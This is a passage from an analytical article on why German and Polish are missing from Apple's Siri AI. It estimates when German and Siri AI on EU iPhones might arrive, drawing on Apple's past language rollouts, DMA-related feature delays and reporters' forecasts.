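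Low priority is the best supported of the three explanations because only it accounts for which languages are missing, though the size of the Swiss market leaves some doubt. Low priority may also have left German unfinished. Technical difficulty is unlikely to be the main cause.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The order in which Apple adds German and settles with the Commission would be the most useful evidence.

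| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| German soon arrives on Macs and Swiss iPhones, with no EU settlement | The closed market was not decisive, and German probably just needed more time |
| German arrives together with Siri AI on iPhones in the EU | Apple was waiting for its main German-speaking market |
| iPhones in the EU get Siri AI, but German follows many months later | German was not ready, because of low priority or technical problems |
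| Italian, Dutch, Danish and Swedish arrive, but German does not | The problem is specific to German |
| Simplified Chinese arrives while Apple still can't offer Siri AI in mainland China | A closed main market does not keep a language out |

German arriving on Macs in the next group of languages would be strong evidence against the closed-market explanation. Its arrival two years from now would be weak evidence, because even a low-priority language is added eventually.

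Test releases could give an earlier sign. The October languages appeared in a test release 40 days before their public release. If German appears in one while the EU talks are still open, Apple is probably not waiting for a settlement.

Anyone with a suitable Mac can also test the technical explanation now by setting the Mac to English and typing the same requests in German and Norwegian, including mail searches and actions in apps. If Siri AI did as well in German as in Norwegian, poor understanding of written German would be an unlikely reason for the delay. Speech recognition and voices would need a separate test.

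### Polish is missing from Apple Intelligence too

Polish speakers are further from getting Siri AI than German speakers. On 27 October, iMagazine's *Siri AI dostępna w kolejnych językach* (2026) reported that Polish was not on Apple's list and that Apple had given no date. The magazine mentioned this because some readers had hoped for quick support after earlier announcements.

Polish isn't among the 16 languages of Apple Intelligence either, so a Mac set to Polish lacks even the features that work in German. Its owner has to switch to another language to use any of Apple Intelligence. The older Siri also doesn't support Polish, as a reader complained in the forum discussion of MacRumors' *iOS 26.1 Adds New Apple Intelligence Languages and Expands AirPods Live Translation*.

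Poland is also in the EU, but Polish differs from German because Apple had already left it out of Apple Intelligence in 2025, before the dispute over Siri AI began. The number of speakers doesn't explain the omission, since Polish has nearly 40 million, far more than Dutch, Swedish, Danish or Norwegian.

If Apple settles with the Commission, Siri AI could come to iPhones in Poland, but only in the languages it supports. To support Polish, Apple would probably first have to add it to Apple Intelligence and build a Polish Siri voice, as it did for German long ago.

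## When German could arrive

Apple's earlier rollout of Apple Intelligence is the closest precedent for both German in Siri AI and Siri AI on iPhones in the EU. Apple released that in English first too, and initially kept it off iPhones in the EU. Five months later, Apple added German and EU iPhone access together. The same interval would bring German to Siri AI in mid-February 2027, but there are good reasons not to rely on that date.

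### How Apple Intelligence reached German

In September 2024, before releasing any Apple Intelligence features, Apple named German among the languages it would add "over the course of the next year". iDownloadBlog's *Apple Intelligence in Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish and other languages* quotes the full list, which also included Vietnamese. The first features came out in late October in US English only, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence expands to many new languages in iOS 26.1*.

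On 21 February 2025, Apple (2025) announced that German and seven other languages would arrive in April, in the same update that would bring Apple Intelligence to iPhones and iPads in the EU. Developers could test the languages from that day. Apple released the update on 31 March, 38 days after the announcement.

Eight more languages followed in early November 2025, including the four Apple has now promised for Siri AI. MacRumors had found them in a test release six weeks earlier, on 22 September.

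### Apple's record on language dates

The table lists Apple's language promises for Apple Intelligence and Siri AI since September 2024.

| Promise made | Languages | Promised for | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Apple Intelligence in US English | October 2024 | 28 October 2024 |
| September 2024 | English for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, South Africa and the UK | December 2024 | 11 December 2024 |
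| September 2024 | German, Vietnamese and others | "Over the course of the next year" | German in March 2025, Vietnamese in November 2025 |
| February 2025 | German and seven others | April 2025 | 31 March 2025 |
| September 2025 | Eight more, including Norwegian and Turkish | "Soon" | Early November 2025 |
| 9 September 2026 | Siri AI in English | 14 September 2026 | 14 September 2026 |
| 9 September 2026 | Siri AI in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish | October 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
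| 26 October 2026 | Siri AI in Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese | End of 2026 | Still in testing on 6 December |

Five of these promises named a day or month that has now passed, and Apple kept all five. Vietnamese, the closest to a miss, was on time if "the next year" meant 2025, but some weeks late if it meant the following 12 months.

Apple has been much less reliable about new features. When it added German in March 2025, it did not release the more personal Siri it had planned for that spring. The Star's *Apple's AI suite expanded to new languages but new Siri still missing* reports that three weeks earlier, a spokesperson had postponed it until "next year".

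Apple's language dates may be more reliable because it tends to announce them late, when much of the work is done. It announced the month for the October 2026 languages only a week before they appeared in a test release. If Apple announces a month for German, people can plan around it, but they may get only five or six weeks' notice.

### What the 2025 interval gives for Siri AI

Apple Intelligence came out in US English on 28 October 2024 and in German 154 days later, on 31 March 2025. Siri AI came out in English on 14 September 2026, so the same gap would put its German release on 15 February 2027.

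This is only one case, and the languages that arrived in November 2025 suggest a very different date. They came 371 days after US English. If German took that long in Siri AI, it would arrive on 20 September 2027.

Apple is also adding languages about four times as fast as it did for Apple Intelligence. French, Japanese and Korean took 154 days to reach Apple Intelligence but only 42 to reach Siri AI. Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese took 371 days to reach Apple Intelligence and will take about 91 to reach Siri AI if iOS 27.3 comes out around 14 December. Because Apple is moving faster and German has lost its old place in the order, the time German took to reach Apple Intelligence is a poor guide to when it will reach Siri AI.

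German and EU access came in the same update, so it is also unclear whether Apple needed the 154 days to work on the languages, to negotiate with the Commission, or both.

Another difference is that in 2024 Apple named German more than a month before the English release. This time, almost three months after the English release, it still hasn't made even a vague promise of German support.

The length of past testing gives a firmer estimate of the earliest date. Apple tested German for 38 days in 2025, the November 2025 languages for 42 and the October 2026 languages for 40. German isn't in iOS 27.3, so the earliest it could arrive is the next update. If Apple began testing that update on 14 December and again needed 38 days, German would arrive on 21 January 2027. For a release on 15 February, testing of German would have to start by about 8 January.

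One reason German could arrive early is that only six Apple Intelligence languages will be missing from Siri AI once iOS 27.3 is out. German has by far the most speakers of the five European languages among them, so it would be an obvious choice for the next group.

### How long Apple has held back other features in the EU

Apple has withheld several features from the EU over the DMA, with delays ranging from three months to more than two years.

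| Feature | Released elsewhere | Released in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence on iPhone and iPad | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| Live Translation with AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months |
| iPhone Mirroring | September 2024 | Not yet | More than 2 years |
| Remote control of an iPhone or iPad through FaceTime | September 2024 | Not by September 2025 | At least 1 year |

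Talks with the Commission ended the delay to Apple Intelligence. The Star reports that Apple announced the EU release after "intensive discussions" and adapted the software to comply with European rules, though the article doesn't explain what changed.

Live Translation with AirPods lets the wearer hear a translation of what someone is saying. Apple left the EU out at launch. iDrop News' *Apple Confirms EU Digital Markets Act Is Blocking New iPhone Features* suggested that releasing the feature there would probably require Apple to open it to other makers' headphones. Apple brought it to the EU three months later, after what it called additional engineering work to comply with the Digital Markets Act.

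iPhone Mirroring, which shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac and lets the user control the phone from there, is the warning case. People in the EU who opened the Mac app in 2024 got only a message that the function wasn't available in their country or region, as heise's *Not just Apple Intelligence* reported. In June 2025, Apple executives told the French site Numerama that they were working to make such features compatible but still had too many doubts about how the EU might judge them, according to Cult of Mac. More than a year later, Godard (2026), in *iPhone, iPad, Mac : 10 fonctionnalités absentes en Europe en 2026*, still counted it among ten features missing in the EU.

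The delay has also affected newer features. heise's *iOS and macOS 26* predicted that the EU would miss out on a 2025 function that shows an iPhone's live updates, such as delivery progress, in the Mac's menu bar, because it appeared to depend on iPhone Mirroring. HomeView, which went on sale outside the EU on 13 November 2026, is in the same position because it depends on Siri AI.

The DMA doesn't explain every feature missing in the EU. MacTechNews' *Echtheitsbeweis bei Fotos* reports that Apple Reference Image, which helps photographers prove that a picture from an iPhone 18 Pro is authentic, is unavailable in both the EU and China, and that Apple gave no reason. The number of missing features is therefore a poor measure of how the DMA talks are going.

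Like Apple Intelligence, which had a short delay, Siri AI is central to how Apple sells new iPhones, so Apple has a strong reason to settle. But a tool that rewrites text needs only the text, whereas Siri AI needs access to personal data and other apps. That access is closer to what iPhone Mirroring needs, and iPhone Mirroring had the long delay.

In 2024, Apple also told people in the EU when to expect Apple Intelligence. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) pointed out in June that there was no timeline this time.

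Apple asked for 18 months in its proposal to the Commission, which suggests the rollout could be slower. If Apple needs all that time, started in June 2026 and can't launch until rivals have equal access, Siri AI would reach EU iPhones in about December 2027. This is a cautious estimate rather than a forecast, because Apple may have asked for more time than it needs and a settlement could cover fewer functions.

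### What reporters expect

Mark Gurman of Bloomberg, who often reports Apple's plans before the company announces them, gave the most cautious forecast. MacTechNews' *Bloomberg*, a summary of his 4 October newsletter, reports that he called a delay of about five months the absolute best case for the EU. That would put the launch in spring 2027 at the earliest, and Gurman thought it could take much longer. His forecast covers the launch on iPhones and iPads in the EU, not support for German. He made it before Apple published its more conciliatory sentence about the EU on 13 October.

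Schwuchow of mobiFlip is more optimistic. In September he guessed that Siri AI would leave beta with iOS 27.4. In mobiFlip's *Apple* (2026), published on 8 November, he changed his guess to iOS 27.5 in March 2027 and expected Siri AI to reach the EU, "and therefore Germany", with the same update. His article from six days earlier explicitly included German.

He bases his reasoning on Apple Intelligence, which came to Germany with iOS 18.4. Apple nearly skipped iOS 27.1, so he counts iOS 27.5 as this year's equivalent. Kirchner's second-hand report of optimism about the EU also encouraged him.

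The comparison supports March as a possible month for German and for the EU launch, since Apple Intelligence gained both with iOS 18.4, but it doesn't support his view that the beta will end then. Apple still described Apple Intelligence as "available in beta" in November 2025, seven months after that update. Schwuchow himself expects Germany to get Siri AI first as a beta, with the finished version arriving only once iOS 28 is under discussion.

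He also raises the possibility that Apple might bring Siri AI to the EU without some of its functions, or show new ones in June 2027 that don't come to the EU at first. In either case, people in Munich might still have a weaker assistant than people in Zurich after the EU launch.

### Separate dates for German and for EU iPhones

German and the EU launch could come in either order, so each needs its own estimate.

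| Basis for the estimate | German as a language | Siri AI on iPhones in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest plausible date | Late January 2027, after the usual testing | Spring 2027, Gurman's best case |
| The 2025 interval repeats | 15 February 2027 | 15 February 2027 |
| Schwuchow's forecast | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| A slower precedent | September 2027, like the second group of Apple Intelligence languages | December 2027, if Apple needs 18 months from June 2026 |
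| No agreement with the Commission | Still possible | No launch of the full version |

March 2027 is possible for both, but it is close to the best case for the EU. A launch there needs an agreement between Apple and the Commission, and they hadn't announced one by early December.

The date for German is harder to judge because it depends on why the language is missing. If Apple is waiting until it can offer Siri AI on iPhones in Germany, German will probably arrive with the EU launch, and any delay in the talks will also delay the language. If German just needs more work, it could arrive in the first half of 2027 regardless of the talks. There is more evidence for the first explanation, so a German release later in 2027 is at least as likely as one in March.

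Apple might announce the dates well in advance. Schwuchow notes that Apple confirmed before the end of 2024 that Apple Intelligence would launch in the EU the following year, and he thinks it could do the same for Siri AI this December. If it doesn't, the next sign of German could come in the test releases in January and February.
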